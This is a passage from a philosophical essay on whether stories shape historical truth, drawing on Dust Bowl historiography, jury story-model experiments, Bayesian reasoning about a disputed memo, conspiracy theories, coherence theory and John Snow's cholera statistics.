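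Cronon observed that much depends on where a story begins and ends. Many histories of the plains begin with a wilderness and end with prosperous farms, so they are stories of progress. The Crow chief Plenty Coups ended his people's story when the buffalo disappeared and their hearts fell to the ground. "After this nothing happened," he said. He meant that nothing afterwards belonged to the life he was describing, and nobody understood him to be denying that a great deal did happen.

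Cronon took White's arguments seriously, but thought that historians' freedom had these limits:

- **Facts:** A history must not contradict known facts about the past. He added that a history of steady progress on the plains that never mentioned the Dust Bowl would immediately be suspect.
- **Nature:** A history of people and their environment has to make ecological sense. Historians can't tell stories about dust in the air if there was no dust.
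- **Communities:** Historians write for other historians, for general readers and for the people they write about, who will all criticise them.

Critics can share a mistake, so the community limit offers less protection than the other two. A history can omit the Dust Bowl without containing a false statement, so a rule against contradicting facts would not exclude it. Such a history is suspect because readers would believe that nothing of the kind had happened.

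Bonnifield and Worster differed in more than how they told the story. They also disagreed about how far ploughing caused the dust storms, and later researchers have tested this. The historian Geoff Cunfer, in *On the Great Plains* (2005), mapped farmland and dust storms county by county. He found severe dust in places where farmers had ploughed little of the land, and reports of dust storms from before most of the ploughing, which counts against Worster. In 2009 the climate scientist Benjamin Cook and his colleagues simulated the drought on a computer. The simulated drought was too mild and in the wrong place when they included only ocean temperatures, but it came closer to the real one when they added bare soil and dust. This counts in Worster's favour, since it suggests that farming made the drought itself worse.

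These results don't settle the matter, but both bear directly on the central messages of the two books. Neither result could show whether the farmers who stayed were admirable or reckless. In *The Virtuous Circle of Facts and Values in the New Western History*, Kearns draws on the work of Cronon and Worster to argue that facts and values should support each other in historical writing. This case fits that description well. Worster asked whether ploughing caused the storms because he cared about the land, but his concern could not tell him the answer.

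### Taking the mill's stories apart

Story A and Story B are simpler than the histories of the Dust Bowl, so it is easier to see which parts of them evidence could settle.

| Part of the story | Story A | Story B | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | The workers won an 8% pay rise. | The owners drew a large dividend and bought no new looms. | Payroll and accounts |
| Causal claim | Higher wages made the cloth too expensive. | Old looms made the cloth too expensive. | Costs, prices and order books |
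| Counterfactual | Without the pay rise, the mill would have survived. | With new looms, the mill would have survived. | The same figures, and what happened to rival mills |
| Implied completeness | Nothing else was decisive. | Nothing else was decisive. | Evidence for other causes |
| Evaluation | The workers asked for too much. | The owners took too much. | Evidence helps but may not be enough |

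A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A historian could test these two as follows, using invented figures. Suppose that once the quotas had ended, the mill's cloth cost £10 a metre to make, including £4.05 for wages. Without the 8% pay rise, wages would have been £3.75, so the rise added 30p. New looms would have saved £1.20 a metre, after allowing for their cost. If we assume for simplicity that the two savings can be added together, the cloth would have cost £9.70 without the pay rise, £8.80 with new looms and £8.50 with both changes. Suppose also that the mill could survive only if its cloth cost less than imported cloth.

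| Price of imported cloth | No pay rise (£9.70) | New looms (£8.80) | Both changes (£8.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9.80 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| £9.00 | Closes | Survives | Survives |
| £8.60 | Closes | Closes | Survives |
| £8.00 | Closes | Closes | Closes |

If imports cost £9.00, the mill would have closed even without the pay rise, but new looms would have saved it. Every statement in Story A is still true, since the workers did win 8% and the mill did close. But a listener will wrongly conclude that the pay rise made the difference. At £8.00 both stories are misleading in this way, because the end of the quotas was enough to close the mill.

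At £9.80, the mill would have survived without the pay rise, and it would also have survived with new looms. Each story is correct about its own cause, and misleading only if listeners conclude that there was no other way to save the mill. Matravers describes this kind of situation, in which two accurate narratives leave very different impressions. However, a historian could tell both stories together, and that history would be more accurate than either story alone.

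The test would be harder than it looks from the figures. "Without the pay rise" could mean that the workers accepted the old wages, that they went on strike, or that the best weavers left for other jobs, and the mill might have survived in only one of these cases. If the owners had already decided to close the mill for other reasons, its costs would not explain the closure. A realist must also explain what makes a counterfactual true, since there is no surviving mill for it to correspond to. The usual answer is that actual costs, prices and buyers' habits make it true. That works for the price of cloth, but it is less convincing for what the workers would have done in 1991 if they had lost. Some of these questions may have no definite answer, which is a reason for historians to claim less, but not a reason to think that telling a story would supply one.

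Evaluation is harder to separate from causal claims than the first table suggests. In an experiment that the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008, participants read about a receptionist who kept pens on her desk. Administrative assistants were allowed to take them, but professors were supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each took a pen, and later the receptionist had none left when she needed to write down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem but not that the assistant had, although both had taken a pen. People seem to choose "the cause" partly based on who broke a rule.

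The same thing could happen at £9.80. Someone who thinks owners have a duty to reinvest will say the owners caused the closure, and someone who thinks workers should not ask for more than a firm can afford will say the workers did. Both can accept every figure. They might still change their minds if they learned that the owners had promised new looms in return for lower wages, or had shown the workers the accounts. This is the best case for White, Ankersmit and van den Akker, because two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about who should have given way. Moral realists reply that judgements about what people should have done are also true or false. If they are right, a historian could be mistaken about this too.

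## Does the story decide which evidence is trusted?

Believers in Story A and Story B may never agree on the evidence about the mill, because they disagree about whether the 1991 memo is genuine. MacIntyre supported a version of the reliability claim with examples from literature and the history of science. Psychologists have studied the question in experiments since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to act as jurors or judges.

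### The same trial in two orders

The American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the story model, in which jurors turn the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that best matches it. Witnesses describe events out of order and leave gaps, so jurors use what they know about human behaviour to construct an account with motives, actions and consequences. The model implies that a juror's decision rests on the story, and only indirectly on the evidence.

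In their first study, people who chose different verdicts in the same case had constructed different stories, although they understood the legal definitions of the verdicts in much the same way. In the next study, participants tended to say they recognised sentences that fitted their verdict, including some they had never heard. But participants may have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

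To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, made some stories easier to construct than others. They played 130 college students a recording of 100 sentences that summarised a real murder trial, in which the defence argued that the defendant, Johnson, had acted in self-defence. Fifty sentences supported the prosecution and fifty the defence. Each side's sentences came either in story order, which followed the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The prosecution always went first. These percentages of students chose "guilty":

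| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The experimenters chose the order, so it gave the students no information about whether Johnson had acted in self-defence. Yet the conviction rate was 78% when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and 31% when only the defence's was. When both sides used the same order, about 60% convicted, so a well-ordered story seems to have helped mainly against a badly ordered one. The students were most confident in their verdicts when both sides were in story order. This fits the model less well, because the model implies that jurors are less sure of a verdict when a rival story is also coherent.

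Only about thirty students heard each version of the single case, and they did not discuss it with one another. Pennington and Hastie found a similar effect in 1992 when they compared evidence presented in story order with evidence arranged by legal issue. In those experiments, how easily participants could construct a story also affected how much information about a witness's credibility influenced their judgments, although they remembered the evidence equally well.

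Much of the later research on order asks whether it helps to speak last. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. Participants who gave a judgement after each piece of evidence put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average if the prosecution came last and 0.48 if the defence did. Order made no reliable difference when participants judged each side's evidence as a whole. Engel, Timme and Glöckner, in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (2020), also found that later evidence had more influence, in two studies with a total of 553 people. How people fitted the evidence together did not explain this effect, so order can affect verdicts for reasons that have little to do with stories.

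Evidence that stories change verdicts does not show that they change which sources people trust. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, come closer to that claim when they conclude that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility and too little to the credibility of its sources. They also tried two of their cases on four trial judges, who used stories too but spent much more time on credibility. Four judges is a very small sample, but if the difference is real, people can learn to ask where a report came from as well as whether it fits the story. *That's not the whole story*, a paper on evidential reasoning, objects that the story model does not explain how jurors assess reliability.

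In the murder trial of O. J. Simpson, a former American football star, prosecutors accused him of killing his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and Ronald Goldman in 1994, and relied mainly on DNA tests of bloodstains. In their story, Simpson left socks stained with Brown Simpson's blood in his bedroom while hurrying to catch a flight. In one of the defence's stories, a racist detective planted the blood on the socks, and in another, laboratory staff contaminated the samples. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, use the story model to explain the acquittal. They call their account speculative, since they knew little about the jurors and were writing after the verdict. The defence also had evidence for its story about the detective, including recorded interviews with him. A juror who doubted the blood evidence because of those recordings was relying on evidence about the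 detective's trustworthiness, and not only on a preference for one story.

### Ratings that follow the verdict

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied how people rate evidence while they are making up their minds. They asked students to judge an invented libel case in which Quest, a struggling software company, sued an investor called Jack Smith for posting a negative message about it on the Internet shortly before its share price collapsed. Each side made six arguments, on questions such as whether the message was well founded, whether it had caused Quest's bankruptcy, and whether the Internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it did not.

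Before the students heard of Quest, they rated similar claims in unrelated examples from −5 to 5. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings so that positive numbers favoured Quest. The 26 students who later decided for Quest averaged 0.37, and the 22 who decided for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. At first, a student's opinion on one point did little to predict their opinion on the others, but by the end, students who accepted one of Quest's arguments tended to accept the rest. Both groups had initially found the Internet a bit like a newspaper and a bit like a telephone system. Later, each group favoured the comparison that suited its verdict and rejected the other. Although the students had split almost evenly, three-quarters chose one of the two highest levels of confidence.

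Most of the change in the students' ratings of the arguments happened before the verdict. Half of the students rated the arguments while waiting for another judge's ruling, which never came, and their ratings had already shifted. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) found such shifts even when they asked people only to memorise or understand the case. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports experiments in which participants who changed their preferred verdict also changed their ratings of the facts to match.

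Holyoak and Simon then tried to cause the shift themselves. They gave 32 students a version in which Smith had a history of honest criticism of companies, and another 32 a version in which he had a history of harming and libelling them. 28% of the first group and 78% of the second decided in Quest's favour. The second group was also more likely to think that Smith's message was unfounded and that it had caused the bankruptcy.

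Some of this is reasonable. A man who has libelled companies before may well have done it again, so his history is some evidence that the message was unfounded. But it is hard to see how his history could be evidence that the message, and not bad management, ruined Quest, so the effect on this point is the best evidence of bias. Holyoak and Simon had suggested that a pure drive for coherence would even let Smith's bad character make the Internet seem more like a newspaper. The ratings did move in that direction, but too little to rule out chance. People seem to adjust their views of evidence more when there is at least some connection between the points they are judging.

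*Information search, coherence effects, and their interplay in legal decision making* (Mischkowski, Glöckner and Lewisch, 2021) again found that people's interpretation of evidence depended strongly on whether they were leaning towards conviction or acquittal. But when participants could choose what to look at next, they looked for information that contradicted their current belief, which the researchers had not expected. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) mentions earlier findings that these shifts in interpretation disappear after some time.

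### When a story should affect trust

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, regard the search for coherence as a useful and mostly successful way of handling complicated evidence. But they think it leads people to break norms of good reasoning, including the norm that reasoning should go from evidence to conclusions, not the reverse. For example, they say a preconceived conclusion should not affect how someone evaluates new evidence. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the memo about the mill shows why it is wrong if taken strictly.

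Suppose that either Story A or Story B is true, and that the memo has an even chance of being genuine. A genuine memo would say "closure planned" with probability 0.9 if Story B is true, and 0.1 if Story A is. A forged one would say it with probability 0.5 either way, since the forger might have been on either side. So the chance of finding a memo that says this is:

- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 if Story B is true;
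- 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 if Story A is true.

The memo is about 2.33 times (0.70/0.30) as likely if Story B is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, readers should multiply their odds on Story B by this number. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.8 for Story B has odds of 4 to 1, which rise to 9.33 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Another reader, starting at 0.2, has odds of 0.25 to 1, which rise to 0.58 to 1, a probability of 0.37.

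They should also change their minds about whether the memo is genuine. For the first reader, the overall chance of finding a memo that says "closure planned" was 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. The chance of finding a genuine one that says it was 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.37. So the probability that the memo is genuine is now 0.37/0.62, or 0.60. The same steps give the second reader 0.13/0.38, or 0.34. Both readers started out giving the memo an even chance of being genuine and read the same words, but they now disagree about how likely it is to be genuine. Neither has made a mistake, so the mild form of the reliability claim is true even of perfectly rational people.

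The readers would make a mistake if they used this result again. If the first reader reweighed the memo using the new trust figure of 0.60, belief in Story B would rise from 0.90 to 0.96 without any new evidence. This kind of double counting might explain why Holyoak and Simon's students were so confident about a case that divided them so evenly. Their opinions of the arguments shaped their verdicts, and the verdicts may then have strengthened those opinions. But the students gave ratings rather than probabilities, so it is impossible to tell how much of their shift came from double counting.

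Other experiments compare people's judgments with Bayes' theorem. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant was guilty, and if she was not. When people judged the evidence piece by piece, their beliefs about her guilt were close to what the theorem required, given their own answers. They did less well when they judged a whole set at once. Those who heard the defence last gave an average final estimate of the probability of guilt of 0.50, although their own answers implied 0.63. Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, found a more serious failure. When the overall facts of a case stayed the same, even massive changes to the stated probabilities made no difference to how many people convicted. Jurors may judge reasonably well whether a piece of evidence points towards guilt, but judge its strength poorly.

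### Five documents

The strong form of the reliability claim would be more plausible if more evidence never brought the two readers together. Suppose five documents turn up, all of which say "closure planned". If they are independent, each of them multiplies the odds by 2.33, so together they multiply them by about 69. But suppose all five come from one person, who has an even chance of being honest, and who would always supply documents saying "closure planned" if dishonest. Then the chance of finding all five is:

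- 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.795 if Story B is true;
- 0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.500 if Story A is true.

These five documents multiply the odds by only 1.59.

| Probability of Story B | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One memo | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Five independent documents | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| Five documents from one source | 0.86 | 0.28 |

Independent documents bring the readers close to agreement, whatever story they began with, but documents from a single source do not. Beyond a certain point, adding more documents from the same source weakens the evidence. With this source, two documents support Story B slightly better than one, but five support it less than one does. An honest source would probably have produced something inconvenient by then, so a perfect record starts to suggest dishonesty.

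The readers converge because they agree about how likely the documents would be on each story. Suppose a believer in Story A thinks instead that nine in ten such documents are forgeries, and that a forger would always write "closure planned". Each document then has a probability of 0.99 if Story B is true and 0.91 if Story A is. Five independent documents would raise this reader's probability for Story B only from 0.20 to 0.28. This reader nearly fits the strong form of the reliability claim, because their suspicion of the documents may itself come from Story A. But the suspicion also implies that somebody at the mill or in the town was producing forgeries on a large scale, and other people can check that. They could examine the paper, ask who had access to the company's letterhead, or look for documents that a forger would have had no reason to invent.

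### Conspiracy theories as shared stories

Some communities have little interest in such checks. Munro and Rini, who analyse conspiracy theories as collective storytelling, argue that conspiracy theorists are not united by the aim of finding the truth. Other philosophers had suggested that conspiracy theorists only pretend or imagine that their theories are true, partly because most of them do so little about the terrible crimes they describe. Munro and Rini reply that some clearly believe their theories. When Romana Didulo, a Canadian who claims to be the country's true queen, decreed that water and electricity were free, some followers stopped paying their bills and lost their supply. Other conspiracy theorists treat their theories as a game, and many are somewhere in between.

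Munro and Rini explain how such different people can take part in one activity by looking at what listeners expect of any good story. Listeners want unexpected events that still follow a familiar emotional pattern, such as anger at a crime and satisfaction when someone exposes it. A conspiracy theory that meets these expectations can succeed whether or not it is true. Participants may also care about truth, but on this account they don't have to. Munro and Rini allow that some conspiracy theories are true, such as the one about Watergate.

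They give the example of "Pizzagate", the false theory that leading Democrats were abusing children at a pizza restaurant in Washington. Its supporters have repeatedly announced that the police had arrested a journalist who had tried to debunk it. The arrests were real, but each time the police had arrested somebody else, in one case somebody with a similar name. The supporters dropped the claim about the journalist's arrest but kept the theory.

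If learning that a report is true would make someone more confident, learning that it is false should make them less confident. The first reader of the memo, who started at 0.80, would have gone up to 0.90 if it said "closure planned". If it had said that the owners meant to keep the mill open, the same calculation would have lowered the reader's confidence to 0.63. Pizzagate's supporters became more confident when evidence seemed to support the story, but not less confident when evidence counted against it. This is what the strong reliability claim would look like in practice, but it doesn't show that everyone judges evidence this way, because other people checked the arrests and found out who the prisoners were.

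In the earlier paper *Conspiracy Theories and the Epistemic Power of Narratives*, Munro explains why such stories can persuade as well as entertain. In 2012 a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut. There was no clear motive, and nothing happened in the following weeks to relieve the grief. Conspiracy theorists falsely claimed that the government had staged the shooting to justify gun control, and presented themselves as the heroes who had uncovered the plot. Their story offered listeners an ending, and Munro argues that people can mistake the satisfaction of such an ending for the feeling of having grasped the truth.

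Munro takes the underlying idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who discussed an ancient example in which a man murders Mitys, escapes justice, and is killed years later when a statue of Mitys falls on him. It makes a satisfying story even if the statue fell by accident. Listeners may feel that the murder explains the death, though the story gives them no reason to think so. Munro relies on philosophical analysis and examples, so he identifies one way stories may mislead people but doesn't show how often they do.

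### Coherence and probability

Adding details can make a story more convincing and less probable at the same time. Suppose the probability that the owners planned the mill's closure in 1991 is 0.5. If they did, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that they wanted to sell the site to a developer, and if that is so, a 0.3 chance that the developer was the chairman's brother-in-law. The probability of the whole story falls at each step:

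1. The owners planned the closure: 0.5.
2. They planned it in order to sell the site to a developer: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
3. They planned it in order to sell the site to the chairman's brother-in-law: 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The last version has a motive and a villain, so it comes closest to what Hastie and Pennington call a complete story, and completeness makes jurors more confident. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. About 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics think participants took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, though Tversky and Kahneman got similar results with wordings meant to prevent this.

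The calculation doesn't mean that historians should avoid details. A letter from the brother-in-law about the site could make the third version very probable, though the neatness of the story would not.

Defenders of coherence have a better argument, from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (1946). If several witnesses who are not especially reliable tell the same story without having been in touch with each other, the story is probably true, because they would be unlikely to agree by chance. The five independent documents are an example. Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), accepts that agreement can be strong evidence, but only if the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility alone. Their agreement is worthless if they copied one another or if what they say has no connection with what happened.

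Even with independent witnesses, a more coherent story is not always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in his book, proved that no measure of coherence could guarantee this. An invented example shows how it fails. Three people each report one detail about the mill. Before they report anything, two possible sets of details have these probabilities:

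| | All three true | Exactly one false | Exactly two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Set 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose the witnesses are unreliable, and each is half as likely to report a detail if it is false as if it is true. Each false detail then halves the chance of hearing all three reports. After the reports, the probability that all of Set 1 is true is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.7 × ⅛), or 0.35. For Set 2 it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.8 × ¼), or 0.29. But if the witnesses are more reliable, and only a tenth as likely to report a false detail as a true one, the probabilities are 0.83 for Set 1 and 0.85 for Set 2.

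The order reverses because which mistakes matter depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Poor witnesses might easily be wrong about everything, which Set 2 rules out, but they might also be wrong about two details, which Set 2 makes very likely. Good witnesses are unlikely to be wrong about more than one detail, and a single error is twice as likely in Set 1. Any measure that ranks Set 1 as more coherent will therefore mislead when the witnesses are good, and any measure that ranks Set 2 as more coherent will mislead when they are poor. Judging which set is more likely to be true requires knowing about the witnesses as well as the story. This is a problem for people who use coherence as a guide to truth, not only for the coherence theory of truth.

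### Evidence first, story last

Historians spend much of their time finding out about witnesses. Aviezer Tucker argues in *On the 'strudel and apples' theory of historiography* that philosophers have paid too much attention to what historians write and too little to how they draw conclusions from evidence. Everything that exists now is an effect of the past, but only some of it preserves information about a particular event. Historians therefore need theories about which traces preserve which kinds of information, and they use these before they write any narrative.

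For the memo, the theories might be about how paper ages, how the mill filed its correspondence, and whether the person who found the memo also supplied the other documents. None of them is about wages or greedy owners, so believers in either Story A or Story B could use them. The best reply to the strong form of the reliability claim is that people do not have to judge every report by the story it belongs to, because they know many things about reports that do not depend on that story.

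Tucker's order is hard to follow. Simon and colleagues' participants began to rearrange the evidence even when they only had to memorise it, and there is no obvious reason why historians should be immune. Historians also need some idea of what happened before they know which archive to visit. But they can take precautions. A historian could send the memo to a paper expert without revealing what it says, and could write down beforehand what would count against her own view. These precautions would be pointless if every test ultimately depended on the story.

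The experiments on stories rely on the same separation. Pennington and Hastie could tell that the order of the evidence had influenced their students only because the recordings contained the same evidence, whatever stories the students made of it. They did not compare the verdicts with what had happened in the fight, so their results cannot show how often a good story leads people to the truth. The results also don't support the constitution claim. If each student's story had made its own truth, it would be true for most students who heard one recording that Johnson murdered the man, and true for most who heard another that he acted in self-defence. Roth, who ties truth to the language and theories of a community, need not accept that conclusion. But anyone who calls the students biased has to suppose that there was something for them to be biased about. Likewise, the two readers who put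 the chance that the memo is genuine at 0.60 and 0.34 are estimating the same thing.

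## Are facts meaningless on their own?

Suppose an expert convinces both readers that the 1991 memo is genuine. They now share one more fact about the mill, but Han would not think they were any closer to the truth. He thinks facts like this only pile up, and that people can be very well informed and still have no idea how to live. Many people who have never read Han agree with him that facts are meaningless until somebody puts them into a story, though it is less clear what they mean by "meaningless".

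### Han, Fisher and Carr

In *Infocracia*, the Spanish edition of a short book on digital media and democracy, Han contrasts information, which is "additive and cumulative", with truth, which is "narrative and exclusive" (the English wording is quoted in Salvo's *The Digital Demons in Democracy*). He thinks that during the pandemic, for example, case numbers made people more anxious because a count explains nothing, so they went looking for stories. In the Middle Ages, by contrast, people understood an outbreak of plague as part of the Christian story of sin, so it was never bare information. He concludes that even thorough fact-checking can't establish truth, because truth is more than accurate information.

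Some of Han's argument is true by definition. *The Business—and Politics—of Storytelling*, an American Affairs review of one of his later books, points out that he uses "information" as a pejorative for isolated data without context. If information lacks context by definition, saying that it doesn't orient anyone on its own adds little.

Walter Fisher, an American scholar of communication, reached a similar view by studying public argument. He set out his "narrative paradigm" in a 1984 article and in *Human Communication as Narration* (1987). He was worried about the debate on nuclear weapons, in which experts' technical arguments shut everyone else out. He thought ordinary people could judge such debates because they judge stories all the time, using two tests. The first is coherence, or whether a story's parts are consistent, its characters behave reliably, and it includes the important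 facts found in rival stories. The second is fidelity, or whether the story fits with stories people know to be true from their own lives.

Story B will ring true to anyone who has worked for a greedy employer, but that is only evidence about employers in general. Fisher also asked whether the statements in a story are facts and whether the story distorts any, so his tests rely on facts that people can establish separately. Barbara Warnick raised a harder objection in 1987. Fisher believed that people naturally tend to prefer what is true and just, and he judged Hitler's *Mein Kampf* a bad story. Warnick replied that it had appealed to a despairing people. Many of its readers presumably thought that it was coherent and fitted their experience.

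Writers who make the claim about history usually cite the British historian E. H. Carr, who wrote in *What Is History?* (1961) that "the facts speak only when the historian calls on them." His example was the death of a gingerbread seller whom a mob kicked to death at a fair in Stalybridge in 1850. A historian had recently mentioned the killing in a lecture. Carr thought this had only proposed it as a historical fact, and that it would become one if other historians took it up.

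Carr was writing about interpretation, not narrative, and he thought historians had a duty to get their facts right. He also said that a mountain can look different from different angles and still have a shape. His example of the killing of a gingerbread seller illustrates the selection claim. Richard Evans replied that Carr had confused facts with evidence. The killing became evidence when a historian used it in an argument, but if it happened, it was already a fact. The story comes from a showman's memoirs, published decades later, so the killing may not have happened, and mentioning it in lectures can't settle whether it did.

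### Three senses of "meaningless"

A stated fact must have linguistic meaning. Anyone who knows English understands "The mill closed in 1994" without having heard Story A or Story B. If they needed a story to understand it, they could not understand the stories either, because stories consist of sentences like this one.

Such a sentence does depend on assumptions, as Lorenz pointed out. Tozzi Thompson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and the Epistemic Value of Historical Narrative*, thinks this is a bigger problem for history than for natural science, because historians' general words classify people, who may accept or reject the classification. But assumptions and general words are not narratives. Some sentences, such as "It closed two years later", do need the rest of a story, but adding the mill's name and the date fixes that one.

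An isolated fact may well explain nothing. The end of the import quotas in 1992 doesn't explain the mill's closure to someone who doesn't know that imported cloth was cheaper. It explains a lot to someone who knows this and also knows that most buyers prefer the cheaper of two cloths of the same quality. In this case, explaining the closure required more facts rather than a narrative.

A fact may also give no guidance on its own. "The mill closes on Friday" is of no use to a stranger, but a weaver will start looking for work because she needs wages. Han could reply that he means orientation in life as a whole, which nobody gets from hearing that a mill is closing. That is fair, but a purpose may still be enough to provide that orientation. A person who has decided to look after an ailing parent knows which facts matter, whether or not the decision belongs to a larger story.

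The claim that facts are meaningless on their own is plausible if it means that isolated facts often explain nothing or give no guidance. Neither reading implies that facts become true only when someone organises them.

### Which truths are worth having?

*Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, offers one explanation of why some facts seem pointless. Kitcher argued that scientists want significant truths, not just any truths, and that significance depends on the questions people ask. Those questions vary with their practical needs and curiosity, and nature doesn't determine them. But the answer to a question doesn't depend on who asks it. Like Carroll, Kitcher used the comparison with maps, whose makers choose what to show but not where the rivers are.

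Kitcher's distinction fits Carr's example well. Someone studying crowd violence in Victorian England has more reason to care about the gingerbread seller than someone studying the cotton trade, but their interests don't affect whether the mob killed him. Kitcher also thought that a society should choose its scientific questions by informed democratic discussion. Han fears that people without a common story can't act together, but on Kitcher's view they could at least agree on what to find out.

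Trivial truths raise a related puzzle. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined someone at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. The count is true, but almost nobody would want to know it. If inquiry aims at truth, it is odd that this truth seems worth so little, and many philosophers have concluded that inquiry must aim at something else.

Nick Treanor rejected that conclusion in "Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry" (2014) because he thought it confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of the truth it expresses. A law of physics and the number of grains in a handful of sand may each take one short sentence to state, but the law may contain far more truth. In that case, someone who prefers physics to counting sand may simply prefer more truth to less.

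This answer is ingenious for cases like the sand, but less helpful with "The mill closes on Friday" and "The canteen closes on Friday". Those two sentences seem to contain about the same amount of truth, although the weaver cares much more about the mill. Kitcher's appeal to people's questions handles that case better. On either account, we can explain why trivial truths are trivial without mentioning stories.

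### Does understanding have to be true?

Someone can know every line of the mill's chronicle and still not understand why the mill closed. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argued that understanding means grasping how the items in a body of information explain and support one another. His example is a person who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America until the late nineteenth century. If the answers came from an unreliable book and were right by luck, many philosophers would deny that the person knows them, but Kvanvig thought the person would still understand why the Comanche were dominant.

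This supports part of Han and Mink's view, since it makes understanding more than a collection of separate truths. But Kvanvig thought that understanding must be true in its essentials and can include only minor mistakes, so someone whose false beliefs about the Comanche fit together well still misunderstands them.

In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that science is full of falsehoods that help people understand. One example is the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as points that do not attract one another, though no real gas is like that. The law is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas in moles, T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 0°C in a 22.4-litre container, the law gives a pressure of one atmosphere, which is within 1% of the real figure. In a one-litre container, it gives 22.4 atmospheres,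 but the real pressure is between 19 and 20 because the molecules are close enough for their attraction to matter.

A defender of narrative could use Elgin's argument to suggest that Story B may be false in detail but still help us understand the mill, as the ideal gas law helps us understand gases. That may be right in some cases. However, physicists can measure how far the law is from the truth, and they stop using it when the error becomes too large for their purpose. A simplified story needs similar limits. If the cost figures show that new looms would not have saved the mill, Story B is not a useful simplification of why it closed.

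### Organising facts without a story

If isolated facts explain little, people have to organise them, but the claim that they need a narrative to do so goes further. Han (2024), in *Theory as Narrative*, begins with Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, who claimed that huge amounts of data had made theories unnecessary because correlations would do. Han thinks that people still need theories and, as his title suggests, he counts theories as narratives. If he is right, people who organise facts into a theory are already using a narrative.

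The periodic table is a good test of whether facts are meaningless on their own. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight so that similar elements fell into the same group. This left gaps, and in the one below aluminium he predicted an unknown metal with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which fitted the gap except that he measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq purified it, measured again and got 5.9.

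The periodic table organised facts well enough to correct one of them, but it contains no events or plot. Its discovery makes a good story, but chemists who have never heard that story can use the table just as well.

Maps also organise facts. Harry Beck's map of the London Underground, first issued in 1933, shows the order of the stations and where to change trains, but not the true distances between them. This makes it easy for passengers to use, but it can also mislead visitors, who may take a train from Leicester Square to Covent Garden without realising that the stations are less than 300 metres apart. So a map is selective and can give a false impression, as a story can, but it is not a story.

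Statistics are the most direct test of Han's example, because he thinks that counting cases explains nothing. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow counted deaths in districts where two companies supplied water. Their pipes ran down the same streets, so rich and poor households used both. Southwark and Vauxhall took water from a part of the Thames polluted with sewage, and Lambeth took it from further upstream. These are Snow's figures for the first seven weeks:

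| Water company | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |

The cholera death rate was more than eight times as high in the houses with the dirtier water. Neither a single death nor the total number of deaths explained how the disease spread, but this comparison was strong evidence that people caught it from water. It was also a good guide to which water to drink.

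The figures would have been equally good evidence if Lambeth's water had always been cleaner. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on Lambeth having moved its intake upstream only two years earlier, though a historian of the epidemic would certainly mention the move. Stretching the word "narrative" to cover tables and maps, as a defender of Han might, would not show that people need stories. Fisher came close to this when he defined narration as words or deeds "that have sequence and meaning for those who live, create, or interpret them". The same objection applies to MacIntyre, who counted theories in physics as narratives.

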